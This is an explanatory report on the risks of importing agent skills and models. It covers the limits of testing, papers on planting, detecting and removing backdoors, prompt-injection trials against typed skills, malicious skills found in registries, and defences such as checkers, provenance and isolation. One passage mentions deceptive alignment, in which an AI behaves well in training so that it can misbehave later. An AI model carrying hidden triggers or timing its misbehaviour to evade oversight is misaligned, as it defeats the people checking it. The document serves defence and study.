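A helpful skill isn't necessarily safe. Chettupalli and Dingari scanned the 87 SkillsBench skills for security problems and found that a skill's risk had little to do with how much it helped. The scan flagged eight skills, and one of them had a real problem.

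Some cheating also remains possible. A tester could leak the secret number to the donor. A donor could include in the import a copy of the task generator or a program that solves its tasks, and the search for leaked answers would not catch either one. Outsiders can confirm that the decision follows from the published records, but not that the stated model produced them.

The trial can only count failures that occur during it, so a procedure that changes one supplier's bank details every December could pass 600 tasks dated in June.

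## Hidden behaviour that tests miss

A trial with no failures limits how often an import can fail on invoices like the ones in the trial. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of invoices at random, the chance that *n* trial invoices all miss it is

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If the fault affects 1% of invoices, the chance that 300 trials all come out clean is 4.9%. After 300 clean trials, the company can be 95% confident that the fault affects no more than about 1% of invoices. For *n* clean trials, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

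That isn't reassuring, because at the earlier figures of $0.50 gained per invoice and $5,000 lost per misdirected payment, the import loses money once it misdirects more than one payment in 10,000. The next table shows how long the company would have to test, at 50 invoices a day, to rule out a rate that high.

| Clean trials | Days of testing | Highest fault rate not ruled out | Expected loss per invoice at that rate |
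|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 1 in 100 | $50 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 1 in 1,000 | $5 |
| 30,000 | 600 | 1 in 10,000 | $0.50 |

These figures assume that future invoices resemble the trial invoices, so they don't apply to inputs that an adversary chooses. Suppose the import skips every check when an invoice has one particular eight-digit reference number. A random reference would match once in 100 million invoices, so a trial of practical size would almost certainly miss it. But anyone who knows the number can put it on every invoice they send. The company can test for triggers it thinks of, such as December dates, but not for every possible trigger.

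### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Inspecting the import may not help either. Earlier work showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no feasible test can detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that a recipient can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

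The approach suits models that are right on most inputs and wrong on a few that an attacker selected. In the main example, a tax authority buys a model to screen tax returns. The model is 90% accurate on randomly chosen returns, but its maker has included a secret list of people whose returns always pass. The authority can't find the list, but it may still be able to work out the right answer for one return from the model's answers on others.

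The idea dates from the 1980s, and the simplest example is arithmetic that wraps around at a number *n*, as hours do on a clock. Suppose a program *P* should add and subtract in this way, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and calculates

**P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) )**

The two *u*s cancel, so the result is *x* + *y* if all three calls to *P* are right. With *n* = 100, *x* = 40, *y* = 75 and *u* = 30, the inner calls give 70 and 45. Their sum is 115, which wraps around at 100, so the outer call gives 15.

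Each call is wrong about 15% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the three is wrong is at most 45%. That is worse than a single direct call, but a direct call on an unlucky pair is wrong every time. This calculation uses a new *u* each time, so it is right at least 55% of the time on any pair, and the user can repeat it and take the majority answer.

| Repetitions | Calls to *P* | Chance that the majority is wrong, at most |
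|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 45% |
| 101 | 303 | 16% |
| 501 | 1,503 | 1.2% |
| 1,001 | 3,003 | 0.07% |

The user never finds out which inputs *P* gets wrong, but the method depends on the errors being scattered. An attacker could make *P* wrong on every pair that adds to 15, which is only 1% of all pairs when *n* is 100. When the right answer is 15, the outer call always adds such a pair, so the vote would fail every time. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore defend machine learning models with questions that each look like a random draw from the model's ordinary inputs. An attacker who has corrupted only a few inputs can't make those questions fail often.

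An older defence, randomized smoothing, averages the model's answers on inputs close to the given one. It doesn't work against a deliberate backdoor, because the attacker can corrupt the model's answers on every input near a target without noticeably lowering its average accuracy.

### Where removal provably works

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that removal works for three classes of problem, all with inputs spread evenly over a known range. In the simplest, the true answer is close to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Suppose the company's model predicts freight charges from weight, distance and other measurements, and its donor has planted a charge of $95 for one particular shipment. The method picks two random points on a line through that shipment. If they lie 1 and 3 units away in the same direction and the model predicts $30 and $50, the charge rises by $10 per unit, so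 the shipment should cost $20. The method repeats this with new points and takes the median estimate, without running the model on the shipment itself.

The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of measurements, and the method needs no correctly labelled examples. Learning the charges from scratch would take at least as many examples as there are measurements, up to a constant factor. However, the method magnifies small errors, because random points tend to lie far from the target when there are many measurements. With ten measurements, guaranteeing a charge within $1 requires a model that is accurate to half a cent on most shipments. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this error growth in a second version, which uses some labelled examples and assumes that no adversary controls the noise in them.

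The method also works when the true answer is close to a polynomial, a sum of terms in which inputs can multiply one another. If each term multiplies at most *d* inputs, the method fits a curve through *d* + 1 points on the line. Errors grow much faster as *d* increases.

The third class covers yes-or-no inputs, written as +1 and −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products, such as 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂x₃. The proof requires every weight in the true function to be either zero or at least *τ* in size. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs meet this condition.

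Suppose *τ* is 0.3 and the suspect model's average squared error is at most 0.0025. Each of the model's weights is then within 0.1 of the true weight, whatever the donor did. Terms that belong in the function have weights of at least 0.2 in the suspect model, and the others have at most 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.15 separates them. The company keeps the list of terms, discards the donor's weights and estimates new ones from its own labelled examples. Any sufficiently accurate model would have produced the same list, so the donor has no influence on the result.

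All three results assume that the true answers have a particular structure. The company can check a model's average accuracy on a random sample, but it generally has to assume the structure. Without some such assumption, removing the hidden behaviour would take at least as much work as training a new model. If the true answers were like a table filled in at random, for example, correct answers for other inputs would give no information about the answer for a given input, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that querying the suspect model would be no more useful than collecting labelled examples.

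Supplier bank details are a table of this kind. Even if an import gave the right account for 999 suppliers, the company couldn't deduce the thousandth supplier's account from them and would have to check its own records.

### A game with a random trigger

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, approached the problem differently. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

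1. The attacker chooses the kind of inputs and an original function that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance selects one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a changed function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from the original on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

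The defender only has to decide whether the current input activates a backdoor, not whether the model contains one.

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the true answers | Nature | The attacker |
| Who picks the input under attack | The attacker | Chance |
| What the defender can examine | Only the model's answers | The whole model |
| Labelled examples of the truth | In some methods | None |
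| What the defender must produce | A safe answer | A verdict on the input |

The defender, given unlimited computing time, can win almost every time if *ε* is much smaller than 1 divided by the *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions of the given kind can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters.

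To win, the defender trains new models on the suspect model's answers and compares their majority vote with the suspect's answer on the current input. Each new model trains on so few examples that they probably include none of the altered answers. For example, if the attacker changed one answer in a million, a training set of 200,000 has at most a 20% chance of including an altered answer.

Some defences need much less computation. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends at a leaf that gives the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of needing 30 questions or more. An attacker who wants to change very few answers needs a leaf that very few inputs reach, which takes many questions. The defender can therefore run the tree once on each input and flag any that needs unusually many questions. But Christiano and colleagues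 prove, again under cryptographic assumptions, that for general programs a defender with realistic computing time can do barely better than guessing.

The weak point of this model is its assumption that the trigger is random. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that if the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could in general do no better than chance. A donor who wanted to redirect one supplier's payments would choose that supplier, so the company can't rely on these guarantees. ARC has the same reservation about its own main concern, an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later, because such a system would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. ARC suggests that records of how an AI model was trained could help even when the model is impossible to interpret.

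The theory is more encouraging when a backdoor comes from imported training data, although such data can also pass on a donor's traits when nothing in it looks wrong. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on training examples. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with full access to the model and as many correctly labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

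Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together as they got more examples. With a much harder secret, both stayed at chance level.

The result covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that one exists. The defender needs examples that set off the backdoor, which usually come from deliberate attacks on the model or from the investigation of an incident. The result also doesn't apply if the donor edits the weights directly.

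### Checking each answer

Testing an import in advance leaves rare inputs uncovered, but the company can also check every answer as it arrives. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed this idea into a theory of *program checkers*. By the definition in UC Davis' *Lecture 10*, a checker for a program *P* meets two conditions:

- If *P* is right on every input, the checker always accepts.
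- If *P* is wrong on the current input, the checker rejects with overwhelming probability.

The checker may do either if *P* is right on this input but wrong on another. It doesn't matter how rare a trigger is, because the checker examines the answer the user is about to rely on.

Checking is useful when it is cheaper or simpler than doing the work. Sinclair (2003), in *Fingerprints, Polynomials, and Pattern Matching*, gives a method for multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a program reports that *A* × *B* = *C*. The checker picks a random list of numbers *r* and tests whether

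**A × (B × r) = C × r**

For tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this takes about 3 million multiplications, while recomputing the product the ordinary way takes a billion. If each number in *r* comes from a range of a million values, the chance that the checker misses a wrong product is at most one in a million.

Sorting shows why the checker needs a complete definition of a right answer. A program that receives 3, 1, 2 and returns 1, 2, 2 has put its output in order but replaced one of the numbers. The checker in UC Davis' *Lecture 11* therefore also tests whether both lists contain the same numbers. It picks a random *x*, subtracts each number in a list from *x* and multiplies the results. With *x* at 10, the lists give

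**(10 − 3)(10 − 1)(10 − 2) = 504**

**(10 − 1)(10 − 2)(10 − 2) = 576**

The products differ, so the checker rejects. Two different lists of 1,000 numbers can give the same product for at most 999 values of *x*. If the checker picks *x* from a million values, it misses an error less than 0.1% of the time.

The company could use this test to confirm that the payment queue contains each approved invoice exactly once. The test would catch a repeated payment even if the import repeated payments only in December, but it would miss a leak because the checker reads only the queue.

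### Code that arrives with a proof

To limit everything a program does, the recipient needs a guarantee about the code itself. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the computer scientist George Necula proposed that the donor should supply a proof along with the code:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read.
2. The donor writes the program and adds notes on facts that hold at certain points, such as the range of a counter.
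3. A tool converts the program and the policy into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. The donor proves the formula and sends the proof with the program.
5. The recipient generates the formula again from the program it received, and checks that the proof is valid and proves that formula.
6. If the check succeeds, the recipient runs the program without having to watch for violations of the policy.

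Suppose the policy allows a program to read only entries 0 to *n* − 1 of the company's invoice table. The program starts a counter *i* at 0. While *i* is less than *n*, it reads entry *i* and then adds 1 to *i*. The formula requires *i* to be between 0 and *n* − 1 at every read. The proof is short. The counter starts at 0 and only increases, and the program checks that it is below *n* before each read. If the donor had written "less than or equal to *n*" instead, the program would also read entry *n*, so the formula would be false and no valid proof could exist.

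Finding a proof can be hard, but the donor does it, and checking each step is mechanical. The recipient has to trust the policy, its own checker, and the tool that generates the formula, but not the donor or the software that found the proof. If somebody alters the program in transit, the old proof will normally fail, and if it still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy.

### Typed skills

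Few donors write formal proofs, but many programming languages check simpler properties automatically. A *type* is a kind of value, such as a whole number or a list of dates, and a compiler can reject a program that uses text where a number belongs. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies these checks to agents. In its system, a skill is a function with fixed types for its inputs and result. The function's body can be ordinary code, a request to a language model, or both.

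When the program reaches such a request, the model writes code in Scala. The compiler checks this code against the surrounding program before any of it runs. If it finds an error, it rejects all of the code and sends the error messages back to the model for another attempt. In one example, a program held a balance of 100 and asked the model to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a number. The model's code subtracted 50 but returned a sentence. The compiler rejected the code before it ran, so the balance stayed at 100.

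An optional part of the system also restricts what the code may do. Reading a file or opening a network connection requires a special value, called a *capability*, which the surrounding program must provide. The compiler rejects code that uses a capability it wasn't given or stores one for later use. The invoice company could give a skill the capability to read invoices but not the one to use the network, so the skill couldn't send them out. This protection requires a "safe mode" that closes two loopholes, one of which lets code start programs outside the system.

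The checks held up fairly well against attack. When Zhao and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the material agents read, the attacker succeeded in 8 of 1,898 trials. Two existing defences each let through one attack in the same number of trials. Capabilities can't stop an attacker from misusing something the task requires, so an agent that has to make payments can still pay the wrong account.

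Writing typed code also made the agents less effective. On a set of 392 customer service tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with an ordinary agent that called the same tools directly. That 14-point gap would matter to most companies, though Zhao and colleagues describe the two as on par. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the code the model wrote for the retail tasks. A weaker model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% without it.

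### What Rice's theorem rules out

No program can correctly decide, for every possible import, whether it is safe. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can give the right answer for every program.

To see why, suppose a procedure could always decide whether a program ever pays an account that isn't on the company's list. Take any program *Q* and write a new program that runs *Q*, discards its output and then pays an unlisted account. The new program makes that payment only if *Q* finishes. The procedure could therefore decide whether any program eventually finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

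People can still prove things about a particular program despite the theorem, as the invoice table example shows. They can also build a checker that accepts only programs it can verify, though it will reject some good ones. Compilers, for example, reject a line that returns text instead of a number even if the program would never reach that line. A recipient can adopt the same rule and refuse any import that comes without a proof.

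The theorem also doesn't apply if the company limits the length of each invoice and the program's running time and memory. The company could then, in principle, try every possible invoice, but there are about 10^180 different texts of 100 characters from an alphabet of 64, so it would still need a proof.

### Why "serves my goals" is hard to specify

Even a perfect decision procedure would need an exact statement of what to decide. The company can write such statements for some of its requirements.

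| Requirement | How to state it | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The result is an amount and an account number | A type | Compiler, before the code runs |
| The skill reads invoices but doesn't use the network | A list of permitted operations | Compiler or proof, before the code runs |
| It takes at most ten seconds and proposes at most 50 payments | Numerical limits | Cut-off while the code runs |
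| The account matches the company's record for that supplier | A comparison | Check on each result |
| The procedure serves the company's goals | No complete statement | People's judgement, case by case |

Zhao and colleagues stress that code with the right types can still use the wrong method or return a plausible but incorrect value. They propose richer types that would also state facts about the result, such as an upper limit on a number. The compiler could then check more of the company's requirements, but someone would still have to write each one down.

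Unlike the other four requirements, the one in the last row of the table depends on facts that no program can read from an invoice, such as whether the goods arrived or the supplier is honest, and on preferences that the company may never have stated. An import could meet the other four and still pay the donor's own invoices weeks before everyone else's. The company could write a rule about payment order, but only after somebody thought of the problem.

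## Shared libraries: who checks and what spreads

Testing an import takes the recipient time and money, but everyone else who uses it can benefit from the result. A company that sees a thousand others using a skill may assume that somebody has tested it. If every company assumes this, a faulty skill can spread to all of them.

### When everyone copies

The anthropology paper *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) models this problem with an imaginary species, the snerdwump, that lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps learn directly from the environment, which takes effort but gives them current information. Others copy a member of the previous generation, which takes less effort, but the behaviour they copy may be out of date.

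Suppose the right behaviour is worth 1 and an outdated one is worth nothing. Learning costs 0.4 and always finds the right behaviour, so a learner earns 0.6. Copying is free. Between one generation and the next, there is a 10% chance that conditions change and make all earlier behaviour useless. If a fraction *p* of the population copies, the chance that a copied behaviour is right is

**0.9 × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − 0.9p)**

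This falls as *p* rises, because more copiers copy from other copiers and the information is older when it reaches them.

| Share of population that copies | Average for a copier | Average for a learner | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 83% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Copying spreads as long as copiers do better than learners. It stops spreading when 83% of the population copies, where both groups have a payoff of 0.6. The population is then no better off than if copying were impossible, a result known as Rogers' paradox. The average payoff would be higher if only half the population copied, but each learner could then do better by switching to copying.

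Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a way out. A critical learner copies first, tests the copy, and learns for itself only if the copy fails. Suppose a test costs 0.05. When copies are good 60% of the time, as they are when 83% of the population copies, a critical learner earns

**0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.79**

Critical learning therefore spreads. Once everyone uses it, each generation ends up with the right behaviour, so a copy is wrong only when conditions have just changed. Critical learners then average 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.91.

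But as the library improves, each user gains less by checking it. In a population of critical learners, somebody who copied without testing would earn 0.90, only 0.01 less than the others. If each test reduced the payoff by 0.10, critical learners would earn 0.86, and users who skipped the test would do better. Untested copying would then spread until copies were good only 83% of the time and everyone earned 0.83. That is still much better than 0.6, but some users would be relying on checks that others had done.

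Enquist and colleagues report that critical learning always does better than pure copying and usually does better than pure individual learning. Critical learning can fail to become established if copying is very inaccurate, conditions change very quickly, or copying carries a much larger penalty than learning. The separate penalty for testing is an assumption of the example above, and it can make critical learning do worse than pure copying.

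These models simplify a great deal. Rogers's snerdwumps either always learn or always copy, which *Rogers paradox a solution* calls obviously unrealistic, and they choose whom to copy at random. The paradox also depends on a changing environment. In *Model 18*, a tutorial that simulates the argument, copying takes over and raises the average when the environment never changes. The example above also assumes perfect tests and that a bad copy does no damage beyond the lost benefit, but neither assumption holds for every import.

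Unlike snerdwumps, companies can also publish their test results. A registry could test each skill once for everybody, using the kind of certified trial described earlier, but the result would apply fully only to companies that use the same agent for similar work.

### Pooling lessons and code

Some groups of agents share what they learn while they are still working. In *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), groups of three agents played the video game Minecraft for 30 game days. The agents played in separate copies of the same world and shared only knowledge. At the end of each day, every agent wrote general lessons that the others could use and private notes about what had happened to it, such as where it had left a chest.

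Every two days, a language model merged the lessons into a shared store. It combined different wordings of the same lesson and noted when several agents had confirmed it. When two lessons conflicted, it first looked for different conditions under which each might hold, such as day and night, and corrected a lesson that was wrong. It admitted lessons that only one agent had reported so that others could confirm them later.

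Code was shared separately and unchanged, because rewriting a working program could break it. A new skill became available to the whole group the next morning. Only its author could revise or retire it, using the group's count of successful and failed calls and samples of the error messages. On day 2, one agent wrote a skill for climbing to the surface, and all three agents were using it from day 3.

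The team compared the full system with versions missing some of its parts. They ran each version ten times, with three agents in each run. Obsidian is a material that agents can obtain only late in the game.

| Version | Deaths per agent | Deaths repeating an earlier one | Agents with diamond tools | Agents with obsidian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 16.2 | 7.4 | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Lessons pooled without merging | 17.6 | 10.8 | 14 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
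| No sharing | 17.4 | 8.1 | 21 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| No memory, lessons or skills | 27.9 | 15.1 | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Most of the reduction in deaths came from agents keeping their own notes and skills, since those that shared nothing died almost as rarely as those in the full system. Sharing may have helped with the later stages of the game, but only if something merged the lessons. With unmerged lessons, fewer agents reached diamond tools than with no sharing. Yuan and colleagues suggest that repeated accounts of the same failure took up the space that a clear rule would have used. The unmerged store held complete instructions for making obsidian, but two agents followed them for days and still failed. The results varied widely between runs and come from a single Minecraft world, so they aren't enough to determine how much each part contributes.

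The store also helped a new group that ran on a different, weaker model. Agents that inherited the store died an average of 19.7 times, compared with 25.7 for agents without it, and seven out of nine found diamonds, compared with three out of nine. Each condition had three runs.

### Can a mistake spread through the pool?

The experiment didn't track false lessons, but its design shows how one could persist. All three agents used the same model and read the same store, so one agent could repeat another's mistake and appear to confirm it. If three agents each have an independent 10% chance of making a mistake, all three will make it 0.1% of the time. If two of them adopt the lesson from the first, all three will be wrong 10% of the time, and the store may record the lesson as confirmed.

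The store also counts how often agents retrieve each lesson, and later searches are more likely to find lessons with higher counts. The count never falls, and it doesn't depend on whether the lesson helped. A mistaken lesson that agents retrieved often early on could therefore keep reappearing until the merging step corrected it.

Code was easier to monitor. In the full system, 62% of calls to skills used one that another agent had written. These calls failed 5.6% of the time, compared with 6.9% for an agent's own skills, so borrowed code was at least as dependable by this measure. Authors revised their skills 232 times, and agents used the skill again after 151 of those revisions. For these 151, the failure rate fell from 31.3% to 7.3%, though it rose after 29 of them. Part of the fall is probably luck, since authors mostly revised skills that had just failed.

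However, a call counted as a success if it finished without an error, even if it did the wrong thing. By this measure, the earlier script that reported 0 resolved tickets instead of 19 would have a perfect record. A shared payment skill that sent money to the wrong account would too, and the good record would encourage more agents to use it.

### Deciding what enters a library

A library can also reject lessons that lack evidence. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) controls both what enters a library and what reaches the agent. Before a task, a separate agent searches the library, picks a few relevant skills and writes a short guide to using them. After the task, a model divides the record of the attempt into subtasks and judges whether the skill, the agent's own exploration, the environment or the scoring caused each result.

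A subtask can change the library only if it succeeds and contains a reusable discovery. The system groups discoveries that support the same change, then either makes the smallest edit that covers them or creates a new skill. If an agent succeeds while ignoring a skill, the system does not credit that skill for the success.

The team tested this on two sets of programming tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. They compared it with a simpler system that wrote skills from finished attempts without judging what had caused the result, and with a fixed library of about 10,000 public skills. The figures are percentage-point changes from the score without skills.

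| Tasks and library | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, SkillsVote | +2.6 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench, simpler system | +2.6 | −4.1 | −1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench, public skills | +3.7 | +4.0 | −1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, SkillsVote | +2.7 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, simpler system | +1.0 | +2.3 | −2.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public skills | −3.4 | +1.5 | −2.3 |

SkillsVote was the only one of the three that never lowered the overall score. Its gains are small, though, and each SWE-Bench Pro task was run only once per setting, so some of the gains could be luck. An overall gain can also hide losses. On the hardest terminal tasks, GPT-5.2's score fell from 40.7% to 34.0% with SkillsVote.

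The public skills had passed checks for format, duplication and quality, and came from code repositories that more than 1,000 users had starred to show approval. GPT-5.5 still did worse with them on both sets of tasks, and on the hardest terminal tasks its score fell from 72.1% to 62.1%. Liu and colleagues also found that stars are a poor guide to quality, because most skills came from repositories with fewer than 100 stars, even after each round of filtering.

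Selecting skills for each task reduced the harm. When agents on the hardest terminal tasks could see the whole library that SkillsVote had built during the test, gains on some tasks raised the average by 3.3 points and losses on others lowered it by 6.7. When agents saw only the selected skills, gains and losses were both 6.0 points. For a library built beforehand from similar tasks, selection increased the gains from 11.3 to 15.3 points and reduced the losses from 3.3 to 2.0. The experiments measured usefulness and didn't test whether the system would keep out a skill that worked well but leaked data.

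### Approval covers one version

Even a well-chosen skill may soon change. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 84,200 skills on the code-sharing site GitHub and about 751,000 recorded changes to them. About 4% of the skills had changed more than 20 times, and 83% of the gaps between changes were shorter than a week. The study included only skills with more than three changes, so the typical public skill probably changes less often.

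Half of the changes aimed to improve a skill that already worked, for example by making its instructions more complete. Even a small edit can change when agents use a skill. The developers of one design skill added keywords about data visualization to its description so that agents would open it for more kinds of request. If an invoice skill's new description also mentioned refunds, the company's agent could start using it for work that no trial had covered, even though the instructions were the same.

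The risk also grows with repeated updates. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that at least one of 20 updates does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

An update intended to improve security may not do so. Huang and colleagues checked 876 such updates with two security scanners and counted the serious warnings before and after each one. One scanner gave fewer warnings after 15.2% of the updates and more after 12.5%. The other gave fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. The rest made no difference to the count. Scanners can miss real improvements, so this doesn't prove that most of the updates failed. But a company shouldn't treat the word "security" in an update's description as evidence that the update improves security.

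People also modify skills after downloading them. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, looked at *forks*, which are copies of a repository that someone else can change independently. Starting from 67,264 forks of six popular skill repositories, they found 1,126 modified versions to analyse. Many of the modifications could affect whether an earlier approval still applied:

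| Modification | Share of modified versions |
|---|---|
| Changed the skill's metadata, usually its description | 18.2% |
| Added a mandatory rule or a prohibition | 14.6% |
| Sent work through an external system | 12.1% |
| Changed where the skill stores its results | 10.5% |
| Weakened or removed a rule | 9.2% |

A fork that removes the check for past payments could keep the original skill's name and most of its text. Most of the modifications were in prose. The main instruction file changed in 79.8% of modified versions and scripts in only 23.3%, so a review that covered only code would miss most modifications. These percentages may not hold for skills in general, because 61.6% of the modified versions came from a single repository.

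### How common are harmful skills?

Wu and colleagues searched the added text for patterns that might need a security review, and found at least one in 18.6% of the modified versions. The most common was a reference to passwords or other sensitive files, in 13.2%, followed by a request to an outside network address, in 5.9%. A match doesn't prove harm, because a rule telling the agent never to open a password file could trigger the same warning as an instruction to open it.

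Confirmed malicious skills are much rarer. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 98,380 skills from two community registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 1 in 630. A company that installed 50 of those skills at random would have about an 8% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. The true rate could be higher, because the study may have missed some malicious skills.

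Attackers can also concentrate on one registry. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security reported that 341 (12%) of the 2,857 skills it examined on ClawHub, the public registry for the agent OpenClaw, were malicious. It linked 335 of them to a single campaign, whose skills posed as useful tools and led people to install software that stole passwords and other data. An average across registries is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any one of them during an attack.

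### Knowing what is installed

A company can make sure it runs exactly what it tested by recording the hash of every file in the skill and refusing any file whose hash differs. This blocks unannounced updates, whether from the donor or an intruder. It also blocks useful updates until the company has tested them, which could mean a new trial every week for a skill that changes often.

The hash covers only the skill's own files. If the instructions send the agent to a web page, or a script downloads another program, that page or program can change while the hash stays the same. The company should therefore keep its own copy of anything the skill needs and test it with the rest of the skill.

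A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the files. The donor calculates the signature from the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key approved this exact version, but that person may be dishonest or careless, or may have stolen the key.

*Provenance* is the record of who made a component, what they made it from, and how it has changed. If a skill turns out to be faulty, provenance shows which other skills were derived from it. Without it, a company that installed a fork might never hear about a warning for the original. For weights and training data, the record should also identify the donor's base model, because hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base model.

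Provenance records are only as reliable as the people and programs that write them. Signing each entry shows who made a statement, but the statement can still be false or incomplete. Merging lessons can also lose their history. In OpenKAGE, each piece of code kept its author's name, but a merged lesson didn't point back to the events it came from. If one of those events had been misleading, nobody could easily have found every lesson that depended on it.

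### Limiting what an import can do

Under the principle of *least privilege*, a program gets only the access that its job requires. An agent follows a written skill using whatever access the agent already has, so the company has to restrict the agent while it uses the skill. To match invoices, for example, the agent needs to read invoices and purchase orders and propose payments, but it doesn't need to release money, edit bank details or send email.

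Liu and colleagues profiled about a million public skills and found that those that had to change files in the agent's workspace or elsewhere on the system outnumbered those that only read. An import can still misuse access that its job requires.

*Isolation* limits the damage when the permissions are too broad or the import does something unexpected. The company can run the agent on a separate virtual machine that holds copies of the day's invoices but no passwords, and that can connect only to the language model. Its only output is a list of proposed payments. Afterwards the company deletes the machine, so nothing the import saved there is available to its next run.

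The list can still contain wrong payments, and if another agent reads it, text in a comment field could influence that agent. The company can reduce these risks by accepting only amounts, account numbers and invoice numbers, and having ordinary software check them. The connection to the language model is another risk, because anything the agent sends to the model leaves the machine.

Reviewing skills separately can also miss problems that arise when an agent uses them together. One skill might summarize invoice details, and another might post summaries to a public project page. Each could be harmless alone, but an agent with both could publish the company's bank details even if neither donor was malicious. Two skills can also give conflicting instructions, such as "pay within a day" and "wait for a clerk's approval".

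Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With 50 skills there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. A general rule can cover many combinations at once. For example, the company could cut off an agent's access to outside services as soon as it opens an invoice, whichever skills it is using. That would prevent the leak, but it wouldn't resolve the conflict over when to pay, and it would block legitimate work that needs both invoices and an outside service.

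### Adopting slowly and removing completely

In a *staged adoption*, a few users install a new version first, and others follow if nothing goes wrong. Suppose 1,000 companies each pay 50 invoices a day, an update misdirects one payment in 10,000, and the bank records that reveal the error arrive five days later. If all the companies install the update at once, they will misdirect about five payments a day, or about 25 before anyone sees the first. If ten companies install it first, they will misdirect one payment every 20 days on average, and will usually discover the first before a second occurs.

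A fault does less damage in the smaller group but takes longer to find. A short trial period could end before any payment had gone wrong, and a longer one delays useful updates. Staging, like any trial, can miss a fault with a rare trigger. It also brings back Rogers's problem, because each company would prefer that others go first. A registry could address this by paying early users or rotating which companies go first.

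Removing a faulty skill from the registry only prevents new downloads. Copies and forks remain on users' machines. The registry can send out a list of withdrawn hashes for agents to check before they open a skill, but changing a single character gives a fork a new hash. The company therefore needs its own list of the skills it installed and provenance records that connect each fork to its original.

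Deleting the skill's files may not undo its effects. If the skill could read passwords, the company has to replace them. If the agent stored advice from the skill in its memory, it may keep following that advice, so the company should restore the memory from a copy made before the installation. If the company trained a model on the agent's work while the skill was installed, the skill's influence may remain in the model's weights. The safest remedy is to return to the earlier weights and retrain without that data, so the company should keep the old weights and a record of which data came from which import.
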